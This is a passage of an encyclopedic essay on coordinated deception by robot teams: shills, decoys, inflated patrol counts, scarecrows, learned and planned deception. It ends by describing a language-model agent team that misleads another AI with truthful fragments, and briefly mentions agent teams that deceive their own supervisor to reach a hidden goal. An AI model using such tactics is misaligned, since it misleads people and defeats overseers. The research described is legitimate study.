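# The ethics of coordinated deception by robot teams

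## What robot deception is, and how teams came into the question

Robot deception is behaviour by a robot, or a feature of its design, that gives a person, an animal or another machine a false impression. Most research on it concerns single robots. In coordinated deception, two or more robots create the false impression together, sometimes through actions that would look harmless individually. The ethical questions are whose act the deception is, how it affects those deceived, and when the team's gain could justify it.

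*Wolves in Sheep's Clothing* (Pettinati, Arkin and Krishnan, 2021) introduces deception by teams with an example about a human crowd. People are milling about outside a stadium, hours before an event, when a woman hurries past them, away from the building. One man notices her but thinks little of it until someone near him rushes off in the same direction. He then suspects an emergency and follows, as do several people behind him. The person who rushed after the woman may have been curious, like everyone else, or may have been working with her.

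In the robot version, the members of the crowd are called marks, and they are the targets of the deception. The robot that hurries off is the leader, and only it has the location where the team wants the marks to end up. The robot planted in the crowd is a shill. It looks exactly like a mark and wanders like one until the leader signals it to set off. The leader and shill make up the deceiving team. In Pettinati and colleagues' simulations, a mark starts to follow once it detects enough fast-moving robots, and the shill adds to that number. Slides from the same research project, *Misdirection in Robot Teams*, compare this to the three-shell game, where a shill plays and wins at an empty table so that passers-by will join.

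Nobody in the stadium case says anything false, and the leader goes where it appears to be going. Whether this is deception, and whether robots can deceive, depends on the definition of deception.

### Three definitions

Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Institute of Technology roboticist whose laboratory did much of the early work, uses a definition from Bond and Robinson's 1988 paper on the evolution of deception, which describes it as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin (2011) preferred this definition to ones based on deliberate planning because it also covers unintended deception. They divide deception into five steps: the deceiver selects a false communication and transmits it, and the mark receives it, interprets it, and chooses its actions accordingly. For example, a predator looks at a camouflaged grasshopper, takes it for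 moss and rock, and does not strike.

The definition suits robots because it sets no condition on what goes on inside the deceiver, but it is harder to apply to a team. The false communication outside the stadium is the shill's run, which looks like the reaction of another independent onlooker. The shill gains nothing by running, and the benefit goes to the team or to whoever sent it. The definition therefore fits only if the team as a whole counts as the communicator.

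*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. An attempt that fools nobody is therefore not deception, although a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Some philosophers widen the definition to include keeping a person in a false belief they already have. Others narrow it by requiring that the belief rest on evidence the deceiver has brought about. On the narrower definition, someone who makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain has not deceived him, but someone who convinces him by writing a bogus treatise has. For robots, this usefully separates deception, such as staging a sprint in front of a target robot's camera, from sabotage, such as breaking into its software and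 editing the count.

Under the traditional definition, people in the stadium crowd can be marks because they have beliefs, but it is harder to count the robots as deceivers. At every time step, the leader in Pettinati and colleagues' simulations adds up weighted pulls (towards the goal, away from obstacles, and in a random direction) and moves in the direction of the sum. Nothing in that sum represents what the marks believe or an intention to change it. The intention belongs to the people who wrote the program. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025) take this view of robots generally in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review of experiments on human–robot interaction. They argue that a robot cannot technically deceive but can be an instrument of deception, and that the humans who develop it are responsible.

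If the marks are robots too, it also becomes doubtful whether the condition about belief is met. A mark robot counts the fast movers, and its count is correct, because two robots really are moving fast. The error is in the assumption behind the rule, that when many others do something, they have good reason to.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, offer an account that requires neither an intention in the deceiver nor a benefit to anyone. A state (a signal, a colour, a way of moving) is deceptive when it has the function of causing misinformation or keeping information from someone, and does misinform. A thing's function is the reason it exists. Natural selection explains why hearts exist to pump blood rather than to thump. An artefact's function comes from its designer's intention, so a screwdriver is for driving screws even if nobody ever uses it. This lets Artiga and Paternotte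 separate deception from error without looking at who gains. A capuchin monkey that gives the alarm by mistake misinforms the others, but misinforming is not what the call is for. Likewise, a robot does not deceive a crowd if a motor fault makes it bolt and people follow it.

Artiga and Paternotte leave open what exactly misinformation is. One measure they discuss comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The information that a message *m* carries about a state of the world *q* is

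I(*m*, *q*) = log₂ [ P(*q* | *m*) / P(*q*) ]

A message thus carries information about *q* to the extent that it changes the probability of *q*. It misinforms when it makes a truth seem less probable or a falsehood more probable. For illustration, a bystander in the stadium example might think there is a 10% chance that there is something worth running to, then raise this to 50% on seeing two people run. If nothing is there, the sight has carried log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 2.3 bits, in favour of a falsehood. The same calculation applies to a machine that treats fast movers as evidence, even if it has counted them correctly.

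On the functional account, the shill deceives whether its targets are people or robots, because its designers chose its appearance and its sprint to mislead. It is already hiding something while it wanders about, before it runs. "Communication" is an awkward word for that. Artiga and Paternotte discuss a similar case, the sea dragon, which fools others by looking like seaweed but, they argue, sends no signal.

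When a robot deceives, the intention to deceive usually lies with its designer, but there is at least one exception. Wagner and Arkin describe experiments from 2007 in which Floreano and colleagues let robots evolve their own signals. When the colonies were genetically mixed and selection worked on individuals, the robots came to signal that they were near food when they were not. Nobody programmed that signal, but if it spread because it misled other robots, then misleading them is its function.

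The wide definition of deception works better for robot teams. It defines deception as causing a false belief, or a false reading in a machine, in a way that serves the deceiver's purpose. A reading is false if what it is supposed to indicate is not the case. The purpose may be that of a designer or an operator. The narrower philosophical definition would rule out deception by robots by definition, and it would not count the stadium trick as deception.

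### Lying, misleading, concealing

Little of what a deceiving team does is lying. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker lies by making a statement to another person that the speaker believes to be false and intends that person to believe. Someone who fakes a limp, or wears a police uniform without being an officer, deceives without stating anything and so does not lie. The same is true of a shill's sprint. The speaker must also take the listener to be a person, and the entry gives goldfish, dogs and robots as examples of non-persons. By this definition, a team that fools only other robots tells no lies, even if it sends them false messages in plain English.

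It is also possible to mislead with the truth. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. He has, and she had a date with him the night before. The leader outside the stadium does something similar without words: it is heading exactly where it seems to be heading, and the crowd draws the wrong conclusion. (Some philosophers use "mislead" more loosely, for causing a false belief with or without intending to.)

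Concealing means withholding a truth that the mark would have used. Silence can deceive, but it is a lie only if the parties have agreed that silence counts as an answer. The shill conceals whose side it is on, and the trick depends on this because a crowd that knew would discount its run. Esposito and colleagues divide deception into hiding the truth and showing something false, and the shill does both at once.

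A team can deceive an eavesdropper by staging a conversation. For example, two criminals who know that the FBI is tapping their telephone can discuss a fake pick-up to mislead the agents. Philosophers call this a bogus disclosure. Under the traditional definition of lying, the criminals are not lying to the agents because they are not addressing them. Two robots that exchange false positions over a channel they expect an opponent to monitor would be doing the same thing. A rule that only forbade robots to lie would not cover this case or the stadium case.

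### Whom, for whose benefit, by what means

*A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (Shim and Arkin, 2013) sorts robot deception into eight types, based on whether the robot deceives a human or something else, such as an animal or another robot; whether it does so for its own benefit or that of the deceived; and whether it deceives through its body or its behaviour. A soft robot that changes colour to match its background deceives humans for its own benefit through its body. A physical therapy system that displays less force than the patient is exerting, so that the patient will push harder, deceives humans for their benefit through its behaviour. Deception that benefits the deceived, called other-oriented deception, has become a research topic of its own.

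The scheme fits poorly with the definition that Arkin adopts, because four of the scheme's eight types benefit the mark, and a falsehood that benefits the mark need not benefit the communicator. Artiga and Paternotte, who cite experiments in which people tell white lies that leave them somewhat worse off, avoid the problem by leaving benefit out of the definition. It is also not always obvious who benefits. Shim and Arkin class a robot sheepdog, which misleads sheep to control the flock, among the deceptions that benefit the mark, but it is debatable whether the sheep benefit.

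The taxonomy classifies the stadium trick, when played on robots, as deception of non-humans for the deceiver's own benefit. The trick fits both categories of means, because the shill relies on its looks as well as its run. The taxonomy has no dimension for how many robots take part or how they divide the work.

### From one robot to a team

Arkin's group had been studying when a robot should trust a human partner. Arkin recalls in *The Ethics of Robotic Deception* that deception seemed the natural next subject, because a good conman must first gain trust. From 2009 to 2011, Alan Wagner and Arkin studied when and how a robot should deceive, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research.

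Wagner and Arkin work out when a robot should deceive using outcome matrices, game-theory tables that list what each side gains or loses for every pair of actions. Deception is worth considering if the robot's result depends heavily on what the other side does and the two sides' interests conflict. The algorithm recommends it in a purely competitive game or a prisoner's dilemma, but not in a cooperative game. Wagner and Arkin tried the algorithm on 1,000 matrices filled with random numbers. About 19 per cent met the conditions, and an agent that deceived in those cases did significantly better overall than one that never deceived. Some of that advantage is built in, because the simulated mark acted on the false matrix either always or 80 per cent of the time. In deciding whether the robot should deceive, the algorithm treats the mark's losses as a sign of conflict, and therefore as a reason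 in favour.

To show how a robot could deceive, they used hide-and-seek. A robot must hide from enemy soldiers in one of three corridors. If it picks the left one, the true matrix gives the seeker +10 for searching left and −10 for searching anywhere else. The robot works out the matrix it wants the seeker to believe, in which left looks bad and the other corridors look good. It then predicts how each combination of the false signals available to it (tracks, sounds, heat) would change the seeker's estimates, and picks the combination that brings them closest to that matrix. In their worked example, heat, sound and tracks that all point to the right-hand corridor give it a probability of 0.93 and leave about 0.03 for each of the others. Because the program models what the seeker will conclude, it comes closer than the stadium robots to what philosophers mean by an intention to deceive.

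The timing matters because muddy tracks are useless once the seeker has chosen a corridor. The hider also needs to know what the seeker can sense, since a heat trail has no effect on a seeker without an infrared sensor. Wagner and Arkin's main hypothesis was that a hider deceives better the more it knows about the seeker's senses. A university press release, quoted in Quiet Babylon's *Your Lying Cheating Robot Heart*, said the hiders succeeded in 75 per cent of trials and attributed the failures to robots that did not knock over the right markers. That is a modest result, since a seeker choosing at random among three corridors would miss two times in three. Wagner and Arkin were wary of such scores, which can reflect an easily fooled target as easily as a good deceiver, and said that they wanted to study deception, not to prove how well their algorithm worked.

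Public reaction was less measured. *Time* put the work among its top 50 inventions of 2010, while *New York Magazine* saw "a stunning display of hubris" and *Wired* thought the researchers might have made "a terrible, terrible mistake". Arkin suspected that the split depended on whether people pictured the deception happening in war or at home. By the time of his *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018), the group had demonstrated four kinds of deception: hiding from an enemy, misdirection, feigning strength, and deceiving someone for their own good.

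In October 2018 the US National Science Foundation began funding Arkin's project on misdirection in robot teams, which ran until March 2021. The project's 2021 poster lists ways to drive a team of robots somewhere, ways to lure it there, and ways to counter both. In the extended abstract *Misdirection in Robot Teams* (2019), Arkin argues that teams should be treated separately because they can do things no single robot can. For example, a few robots can pass for many, a team can bluff about where its strength lies, and some members can distract an opponent while the rest move.

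The ethical question starts in the same abstract, where Arkin writes that the benefits to the deceiving team are clearly apparent. But Arkin knew of "limited, if any, research" on coordinated misdirection by robot teams, especially teams whose robots differ in capability, "let alone the ethical aspects of group deception". Arkin also remarks that shills by themselves make a team heterogeneous. Even identical machines can differ in role, however, and this may not raise the same moral questions as a difference in sensors, speed or weapons. *Misdirection and Counter-deception in Robot Teams* (2022), an abstract from after the project had ended, repeats the observation about benefits and limited research almost word for word.

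Three newer works do little to advance the question of team deception that Arkin took up. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) studies playful deception by one robot. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, distinguish four levels at which a system may present itself as humanlike, from not at all to an explicit claim to be a self with feelings. The broadest of the three, a review by Esposito and colleagues, narrowed 439 records to 16 experiments with 2,663 participants in total. In one experiment a robot blames its human partner for its own mistake, and in another a robot misreports its move at rock-paper-scissors. The review excluded research on robots that deceive only other robots, because it reveals nothing about how people respond, so the stadium crowd example with robots as the targets would not have qualified.

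## How robot teams deceive

Robot teams can mislead by planting members among their targets, by making a few robots look like many, or by including robots that appear to have an ability they lack. In each case the target relies on a count of robots, which a single deceiver would find hard to fake. Engineers have tested these methods mostly in simulation, with other machines as the targets.

### Shills

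In Pettinati and colleagues' simulations, which Arkin's project slides date to 2020, the marks follow a rule that the sociologist Granovetter proposed for human crowds in 1978. People join an action once they have seen enough others do it, and how many is enough varies from person to person.

Each mark applies the rule once per simulated second. It estimates the speed of every robot within range and not behind an obstacle from the distance that robot covered in the past ten seconds. It then counts the robots moving faster than a fixed limit. If the count reaches the mark's threshold, the mark heads towards those robots. Otherwise, it mills about. A mark that follows soon moves fast too, which raises the count for the others. It goes back to milling about whenever it loses sight of too many fast robots.

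Once the leader signals, a shill is drawn both to the leader and to every fast robot nearby. The marks respond to the leader as they would to any other fast robot.

The leader had 2,000 simulated seconds to bring the marks 200 metres across an open field, from one circle of ten-metre radius to another. Pettinati and colleagues tested 30 combinations, varying the number of shills, the number of marks, the marks' thresholds, the size of any obstacle, and how strongly the shills were drawn to fast movers. The table gives the median share of twelve marks that reached the goal.

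| Marks and setting | No shill | One shill | Two shills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All easily led, no obstacle | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All easily led, small obstacle | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.583 |
| All easily led, large obstacle | 1.0 | 0.708 | 0.667 |
| Some hard to persuade, no obstacle | 0 | 0.417 | 1.0 |
| Some hard to persuade, large obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Easily led marks had thresholds of 1 or 2, and the leader could usually collect them without help. With an obstacle, the medians were lower with two shills than with none. These differences were not statistically significant, but they provide no evidence that shills helped.

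The harder group had one mark with a threshold of 1, two marks at each threshold from 2 to 6, and one at 7. When the leader sets off alone, only the mark with a threshold of 1 has reason to follow. One shill brings the number of fast movers to two, so three marks can leave at once. A second shill brings it to three, so five marks can.

Based on the thresholds alone, the leader should be able to get every mark to follow without shills. The first follower brings the count to two, so the pair with a threshold of 2 joins and brings it to four. The marks with thresholds of 3 and 4 then join and bring it to eight, which is enough for all the rest. In the simulations, however, this process usually stopped early, probably because marks detect only nearby robots and the leader does not wait, so the early followers may be out of range before the count builds up. Adding shills makes the starting group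 larger.

With no obstacle, two shills brought all the marks to the goal in nine runs out of ten, but only when Pettinati and colleagues weakened the shills' attraction to the flock. When the attraction was strong, the median stayed below 0.25 with or without shills. As the group caught up with the leader, the flock's pull cancelled the leader's, and the group often stopped just short of the goal.

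The large obstacle caused a different failure. The shills and their followers stalled behind it while the leader carried on to the goal. Only the leader had the goal's location, so a shill that lost sight of the leader had nothing to head towards. Pettinati and colleagues suggest that shills could try to keep the leader in view or be given the goal's location. But they also point out that every behaviour added to a shill makes it less like a mark, and so easier to expose.

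Later trials used real robots. Arkin's slides show a leader and one shill drawing three other robots across the Robotarium, a robotics test bed at Georgia Tech. In one trial with an obstacle, the group split.

The stadium story is about people, but the targets in these experiments were all machines that followed a fixed rule. They could not ask the running robot what was happening or remember that the last rush had led nowhere. Granovetter's model gives some reason to expect people to follow a crowd, but the simulations do not test whether people would follow a crowd of robots.

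### Pushing and pulling

Before the shill experiments, the same laboratory tried a method closer to herding. Pettinati and colleagues write that, unlike in the shill experiments, the marks in this 2019 system could tell the deceiving robots from their own kind.

One robot drove the marks from behind, like a sheepdog, while others in front gave off a signal that attracted them. The design was based partly on the "Judas" sheep that slaughterhouses keep to lead other sheep in. The signal is the deceptive part because it could falsely indicate safety or something of interest, whereas driving works by threat and need not create a false belief.

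Neither pushing nor pulling robots worked well alone. In 2,000 simulated seconds, a lone pusher brought no marks to the goal. It scattered the group and then got stuck in the middle of it. Pullers alone brought between 18 and 25 per cent of a group of four to the goal on open ground. One pusher and one puller together brought all four in all twenty runs.

A larger group was harder to move. With twelve marks on open ground, a pusher and one puller delivered 46 per cent of them on average, and adding a second puller raised this to 58 per cent. No run delivered all twelve. With only four marks, a second puller made the team less effective because it loosened the group and slowed it down. Adding deceivers therefore does not always help, and the number a team needs depends on the size and habits of the group.

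### Robots that block misdirection

By March 2021, Shengkang Chen and Arkin had built robots, which they called counter-misdirection agents, to stop a shill team. These robots have no information about where the leader is heading and cannot tell leaders or shills from marks, so they treat every fast mover as a possible mark.

A blocking robot wanders with the crowd until the number of fast movers passes its own threshold. It then stops and records their positions for a while, to work out where the centre of the group is and how fast the group is moving. If **c** is the centre as measured from the blocking robot, and **f** is the group's velocity, the robot looks for a time *m* and a velocity **g** of its own, within its top speed, such that

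**c** + *m***f** = *m***g**

The left side is the group's position after time *m*, and the right side is the robot's. When the robot reaches the meeting point, it turns black, and the marks are programmed to retreat from black robots. Several blocking robots spread out across the group's path and form a barrier without exchanging messages. The leader and shills do not react to black, so they pass through while the marks stay behind.

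In simulations with a leader, two shills and four marks, all the marks reached the leader's goal when no robots blocked them. One blocking robot cut the share that reached it to 52 per cent, three cut it to 13.9 per cent and five to 2 per cent. With eight marks, the figures were 58.6, 22 and 4.7 per cent. Each figure is an average of 50 runs. A single blocker did poorly because it repelled only marks within 16 metres, and marks could follow a robot up to 30 metres away, so they could go round the blocker.

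The method's weakness is its assumption that the group moves in a straight line. When the leader wandered more, the blockers misjudged where to stand. At the highest level of wandering tested, 25 per cent of the marks got past five blockers, and 47.3 per cent got past three. A leader could therefore zigzag on purpose. Trials on the Robotarium used four marks, with no blockers, then one, then three. The three blockers stopped the marks.

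This defence leaves people deceived but overrides one built-in reaction, following a crowd, with another, fleeing a colour. It reacts to any group of fast movers, whatever their reason for moving. If the woman outside the stadium had been running to a real emergency, the same robots would have held back people who might have helped. Chen and Arkin's results show how well the barrier stops a crowd, but not how often it would stop one that wasn't being deceived, because every crowd in the main experiment was following a deceiver.

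### False numbers

A patrol can also mislead an intruder about how many robots it has. In *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (2017), Talmor and Agmon worked out the limits of this method, which they called window deception, when the intruder can watch only part of the boundary.

Suppose the boundary is a closed loop of *N* segments, and each of *k* identical robots moves one segment per unit of time. The watcher sees one stretch of the loop, the window *W*, but not the rest, *F*. These contain |*W*| and |*F*| segments, so |*W*| + |*F*| = *N*. An honest patrol spaces its robots evenly, *N*/*k* segments apart, and they all move in the same direction at any moment. A watcher who knows this can work out the total number of robots from the spacing in the window. To pass for a larger number, *k*′, the robots in the window must travel closer together,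 *N*/*k*′ segments apart.

The trick cannot last if the robots never turn round and always move at the same speed. Each robot takes *N* units of time to complete a lap, so with *k* robots the watcher sees an arrival every *N*/*k* units on average. A larger patrol of *k*′ robots would produce one every *N*/*k*′ units. With 120 segments, ten robots arrive every 12 units on average, while sixteen would arrive every 7.5. The real team can match the faster rate only until it runs out of robots waiting to enter, and then a gap appears.

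Faster robots could close the gap by hurrying through the unseen part. If they cover *v* segments per unit of time there, a lap takes |*W*| + |*F*|/*v* units, and the largest number they can imitate is given by

*k*′ ≤ *Nvk* / (|*F*| + *v*|*W*|)

The other solution is a random patrol, which needs no extra speed. At each step, the robots all keep going with a certain probability and otherwise all turn round. Patrols with too few robots to catch every intruder use this method because it makes them harder to predict. The method also makes a patrol easier to fake, because a robot that has just left the window will often have to come back in and can wait nearby instead of going all the way round.

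Talmor and Agmon therefore keep some robots just beyond each edge of the window, at the same close spacing, copying every move of the robots inside. At least one more robot roams the rest of the boundary and fills in where one of these groups runs short. The limit is then

*k*′ ≤ 2*Nk* / (|*F*| + 2|*W*|)

If ten robots patrol a boundary of 120 segments and the watcher sees 30 of the segments, the team can pass for at most 16 robots, since (2 × 120 × 10) / (90 + 60) = 16. The watcher then sees about four robots at any moment, instead of the two or three that an honest patrol of ten would show. Robots that turn at random can therefore exaggerate their numbers as much as robots that move at double speed when out of sight.

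Since |*F*| + |*W*| = *N*, the denominator equals *N* + |*W*|. This is always more than *N*, so a team can never pass for twice its size by this method. The more the watcher sees, the less the team can exaggerate its size. If the window covered half of the boundary, ten robots could pass for thirteen at most, and if it covered the whole boundary, the deception would be impossible.

Random moves sometimes include a long run in one direction, which would use up the robots waiting at one edge. Before that happens, the team switches to a sequence of moves that brings every robot in the window back to where it was, facing the same way. To make this look random, the program draws the moves at random and then edits them as little as possible, mostly by changing their order. The proof requires the average rate of turning to match that of a genuine random patrol. A watcher who tested for subtler patterns,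 such as how often the robots return to the same spot, might still notice a difference.

Keeping up the display leaves fewer robots to guard the part the intruder cannot see. In the example, if four robots are in the window and two wait beyond each edge, only two remain for the other 60 segments, where an honest patrol would have five. Talmor and Agmon assume that intruders will enter only through the stretch they can watch, and leave the effect on the unseen part for future work. An intruder who guessed at the trick, or simply preferred a place they had not been watching, would face a weaker guard because of the deception.

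### False capability

Talmor and Agmon's other method uses "scarecrows", robots that look like the rest of the patrol but have no sensors and so cannot detect an intruder. Scarecrows are cheaper and easier to maintain than working robots. Unlike the identical robots in window deception, the members of a team with scarecrows differ in what they can do, which may matter morally as well as tactically.

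Suppose *k* real robots and *s* scarecrows patrol at random, and the intruder takes all of them for real. Being rational, the intruder picks one of the points where a patrol of *k* + *s* robots would be least likely to catch anyone. The robots are far enough apart that only the nearest one on either side could reach that point in time. Each of those is real with probability *k*/(*k* + *s*), so

true chance of detection = *k*/(*k* + *s*) × expected chance of detection

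If a team has four real robots and four scarecrows, an intruder who expects a 0.6 chance of being caught faces a true chance of 0.3 on average. The team cannot change this average by rearranging the scarecrows.

The arrangement of the robots does matter on a steady patrol, where they never turn round. For example, eight robots circling 120 segments are 15 segments apart. If breaking in takes 15 units of time, the patrol appears to catch everyone, because a robot always passes in time. If every other robot is a scarecrow, the real ones are 30 segments apart and catch only half of the intruders. Talmor and Agmon show that the best arrangement spreads the scarecrows evenly between the real robots, because bunching them together leaves long stretches that no working robot reaches in time.

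They add that an intruder facing a random patrol who knew that the team included scarecrows would still choose the same entry points, because scarecrows do not change where the weak points are. That is true of where the intruder would enter, but knowing about the scarecrows might make the intruder much more willing to try, since the risk is half what it appears to be. An intruder who could tell which robots were scarecrows would do better still by entering between two of them.

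The model assumes that the intruder always tries to get in, so the formula leaves out any value the scarecrows have as a deterrent. For a patrol of a given apparent size, the calculations show that replacing a scarecrow with a real robot always improves detection. The argument for scarecrows is therefore about cost and appearances. Talmor and Agmon's evidence consists of proofs and calculations about a perfectly rational intruder, not observations of how people react to a patrol.

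Another kind of bluff is modelled on birds. Arabian babblers sometimes mob a predator, gathering to harass it until it gives up. A weak bird that joins in is pretending to be fitter than it is, and is likely to be caught if the predator attacks. Davis and Arkin (2012), in *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and Its Role in Bio-inspired Autonomous Robotic Agents*, simulated such mobs to see when bluffing is beneficial.

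The theory behind their model starts from the handicap principle, which holds that animal signals are honest if faking them is hard or dangerous enough. Confronting a predator, for example, is too risky for a weak bird but not for a strong one. Biologists later argued that some bluffing can persist without the system of signals breaking down.

Summarising the results in *Robots that Need to Mislead* (2012), Arkin writes that bluffing is the best strategy when it brings the mob up to the smallest size that makes the predator flee. For example, suppose a predator flees when it faces six birds. If four strong birds and two weak ones confront it, it leaves and no bird is harmed. If there are only three strong birds, the same two bluffers make a mob of five, so the predator attacks and can easily catch the weak birds. In mobs too small to make the predator flee, deaths were lowest when every bird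 was honest. When Davis and Arkin reduced the penalty for bluffing, bluffing could also lower the death rate when the predator attacked.

Like the shills, the bluffers matter most when the group is just short of a threshold. But a bluffing bird may die if it fails to persuade a predator, whereas a shill loses nothing if it fails to persuade a crowd. A robot team that bluffed the way these birds do would be putting its weakest members in front of the enemy.

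Arkin had military uses in mind. In Machine Design's *Developing deception robots and intelligent machines*, he suggests that a robot under threat might pretend it can fight, since honesty about its abilities could lead to its capture or destruction. In 2012 the mobbing results came only from simulation, though Arkin wrote that the group was moving the work onto real robots. He also cautioned that the field had mainly studied single encounters, and that sustaining a deception would require a much better model of the target's mind. A predator that had attacked a bluffing mob and won might not be deterred by the next one.

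### Teams that learn or plan a deception

In all of these systems, a programmer chose the trick. In *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary*, Ghiya and Sycara (2020) instead let a team find one through reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results. Two or three simulated agents guard the same number of sites, only one of which is valuable. The agents know which one it is, but an adversary has to infer it from how they move.

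Ghiya and Sycara at first rewarded the team for keeping the adversary away from the valuable site, but the agents never settled on any sensible behaviour. They then trained the agents in two stages. The agents first learned to cover all the sites, with one agent at each. Ghiya and Sycara then added a reward for deception, with a weight of between 10 and 40 per cent, and the agent responsible for the valuable site learned to stay a short distance away from it.

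The deception worked because the adversary always went to the site that had an agent closest to it. As the weight on deception rose from 10 to 40 per cent, the average number of times the adversary chose the true target fell from 19.8 to 11.6 with a team of two agents, and from 11.3 to 8.5 with a team of three. But the agents also did their original job less well. The average number of time steps in which the team of two covered its sites closely fell from 38.5 to 14.4, and at a weight of 50 per cent training failed altogether.

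Ghiya and Sycara deliberately rewarded deception, but they did not instruct the agent to hang back. The strength of the result is hard to judge because the opponent followed one fixed rule. An adversary that could learn might work out that the site whose guard hangs back is the one to visit. Ghiya and Sycara name learning adversaries as a next step.

Newer work gives teams more flexible ways to deceive. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) is about finding hostile robots inside a swarm whose members are trying to spread out evenly over an area. The robots broadcast their positions and move away from one another, and the hostile ones exploit this. One type heads straight for a place of interest and broadcasts false positions until it arrives. This is closer to lying than anything a shill does, because the false content is in a message. It also shows how much a cooperative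 team depends on honest reports from its members.

Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, address how a team can hide where it is going. They describe methods for more than one agent as "limited". Their planner can use what they call exaggeration, where a robot heads for a false goal before turning to the true one, or ambiguity, where it stays about equally far from both for as long as possible.

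At each stage the planner lists the short paths a robot could take next and gives each path *A* a cost, *C*(*A*). Progress towards the true goal lowers the cost, and so does progress towards the false goal, with a separate weight for each. The planner then picks a path at random, with probability

*P*(*A*) = e^(−λ*C*(*A*)) / Σ e^(−λ*C*(*A*′))

where the sum runs over all the available paths and λ controls how strongly the planner favours cheap ones. If λ is 0.8, for example, and a step towards the false goal costs 4 less than a step away from it, the robot is about 25 times as likely to take the step towards the false goal. The operator can change the weights during the run, and so can turn the deception up, down or off while the robots are moving.

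For a team, the planner adds each robot's costs to any costs that depend on the robots' joint positions, then chooses a combined plan. In the basic version, every robot has the positions, true goals and false goals of all the others, whereas the shills in Pettinati and colleagues' teams had no information about where they were going.

Fully coordinating a robot team takes a lot of computation. A robot that can move in four directions and looks three steps ahead has 64 possible paths, and five such robots have more than a billion combinations of paths. Fang and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this computation, such as discarding unpromising paths early or letting the robots plan separately and share only where they will end up.

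Earlier research also examined teams that deceive their own supervisor, the person or system in charge of them, rather than an opponent. The agents stay as close as they can to the behaviour the supervisor expects while ensuring that at least one of them achieves a hidden objective.

Fang and colleagues' planner goes further than the shill experiments in how a team can coordinate a deception and adjust it along the way, but its model of the target is no more advanced. The observer in the model only watches, and assumes that every robot will take the best route to its goal. For evidence about people, Fang and colleagues cite human studies that supported an earlier planner by Savas and colleagues, which theirs builds on, but that planner guided a single agent. People might find a coordinated team more convincing than one robot, or they might detect the deception sooner because there is more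 to notice.

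## Whose deception it is, and who answers for it

Neither the leader nor the shill outside the stadium represents what the crowd will conclude, yet people in the crowd form a false belief. The deception seems to belong to the team but not to any robot in it, and it is not obvious who should answer for it. Philosophers have studied a closely related problem, lying by companies and governments, but their accounts only partly fit robot teams. Three imaginary teams show which parts fit.

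Three robots guard a fence. Each broadcasts a time and place whenever it passes another robot, and every broadcast is true. Because the same three robots keep passing one another, someone listening in hears a dozen sightings an hour and concludes that about a dozen robots are on patrol.

An operator sends a decoy robot with bright lamps to the east gate of a compound so that the guards will gather there while a second robot slips in from the west. The decoy's software contains a route and a lamp setting, but nothing about the guards or the second robot.

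The last team guards a warehouse and learns its behaviour through training. Its engineers reward it whenever intruders fail to reach the goods. After many simulated break-ins, the robots start clustering round an empty shed, which draws the intruders there. The engineers did not ask for a trick or write one into the reward.

### When every report is true

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives a leading account of group lying in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021). On her definition, quoted by Hormio (2022) in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, a group lies to someone if it states something to them, believes that it is false, and intends to be deceptive about it by stating it. Being deceptive includes hiding the truth as well as planting a falsehood. For Lackey, a group believes something when a significant share of its operative members, those with authority over the matter, believe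 it and their reasons do not clash.

Nobody in the fence team has stated that there are a dozen robots. Lackey allows that a group can assert something jointly when its members coordinate their actions to convey it, and a patrol that timed its broadcasts for effect might seem to do this. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, objects that such a definition turns hints into assertions. Marsili imagines a company that knows its new e-cigarettes can explode but advertises only that the smoke is safe, which is true. Like Mary's answer about Valentino, this misleads without being a lie. To assert something, a group has to state it outright, present it as true and commit itself to it, which means owing reasons if anyone challenges the claim and facing penalties, such as a damaged reputation, if it proves false.

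AI agents can already mislead people's software in much the way the fence team misleads its listener. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of three language-model agents built to do this. A Writer collects truthful fragments about a real event, an Editor arranges them into a series of posts, and a Director checks the posts against the source records and guides revisions. The posts never present the target claim as fact. In one case, they placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack on Charlie Hebdo and later reported his death. An AI agent that read them concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths.

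Hu and colleagues tried this on 14 models with 1,090 rumours from six events, and twelve of the models accepted the rumour in more than 65 per cent of runs. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full team succeeded in 77.0 per cent of runs, against 26.8 per cent for one agent working from a single prompt. The team also revised its drafts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using more agents. The posts did not establish that the rumours were true, but some may have been, so a model that accepted one did not necessarily end up with a false belief.

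Each of these posts would pass a fact-check, but the team's purpose is to mislead, because Hu and colleagues gave it a rumour to promote. The fence robots have no such goal, so whether they deceive depends on why they broadcast as they do. The team deceives if the operator chose the rule to make three robots sound like twelve. If the rule is there to prevent collisions and nobody has thought about listeners, the false count is an accident. On Artiga and Paternotte's functional account, only the first rule has the function of misinforming, because the operator chose it for its effect on listeners.

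In an intermediate case, the operator later learns how outsiders count the robots, sees that break-ins have fallen, and keeps the rule for that reason. The rule is then in place partly because it misleads, so the team now deceives, even though the broadcasts are as true as before and no robot has changed. A team can therefore deceive when none of its robots does, as long as someone, or some process of selection, keeps the arrangement because of the false belief it causes.

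### Acting on someone else's plan

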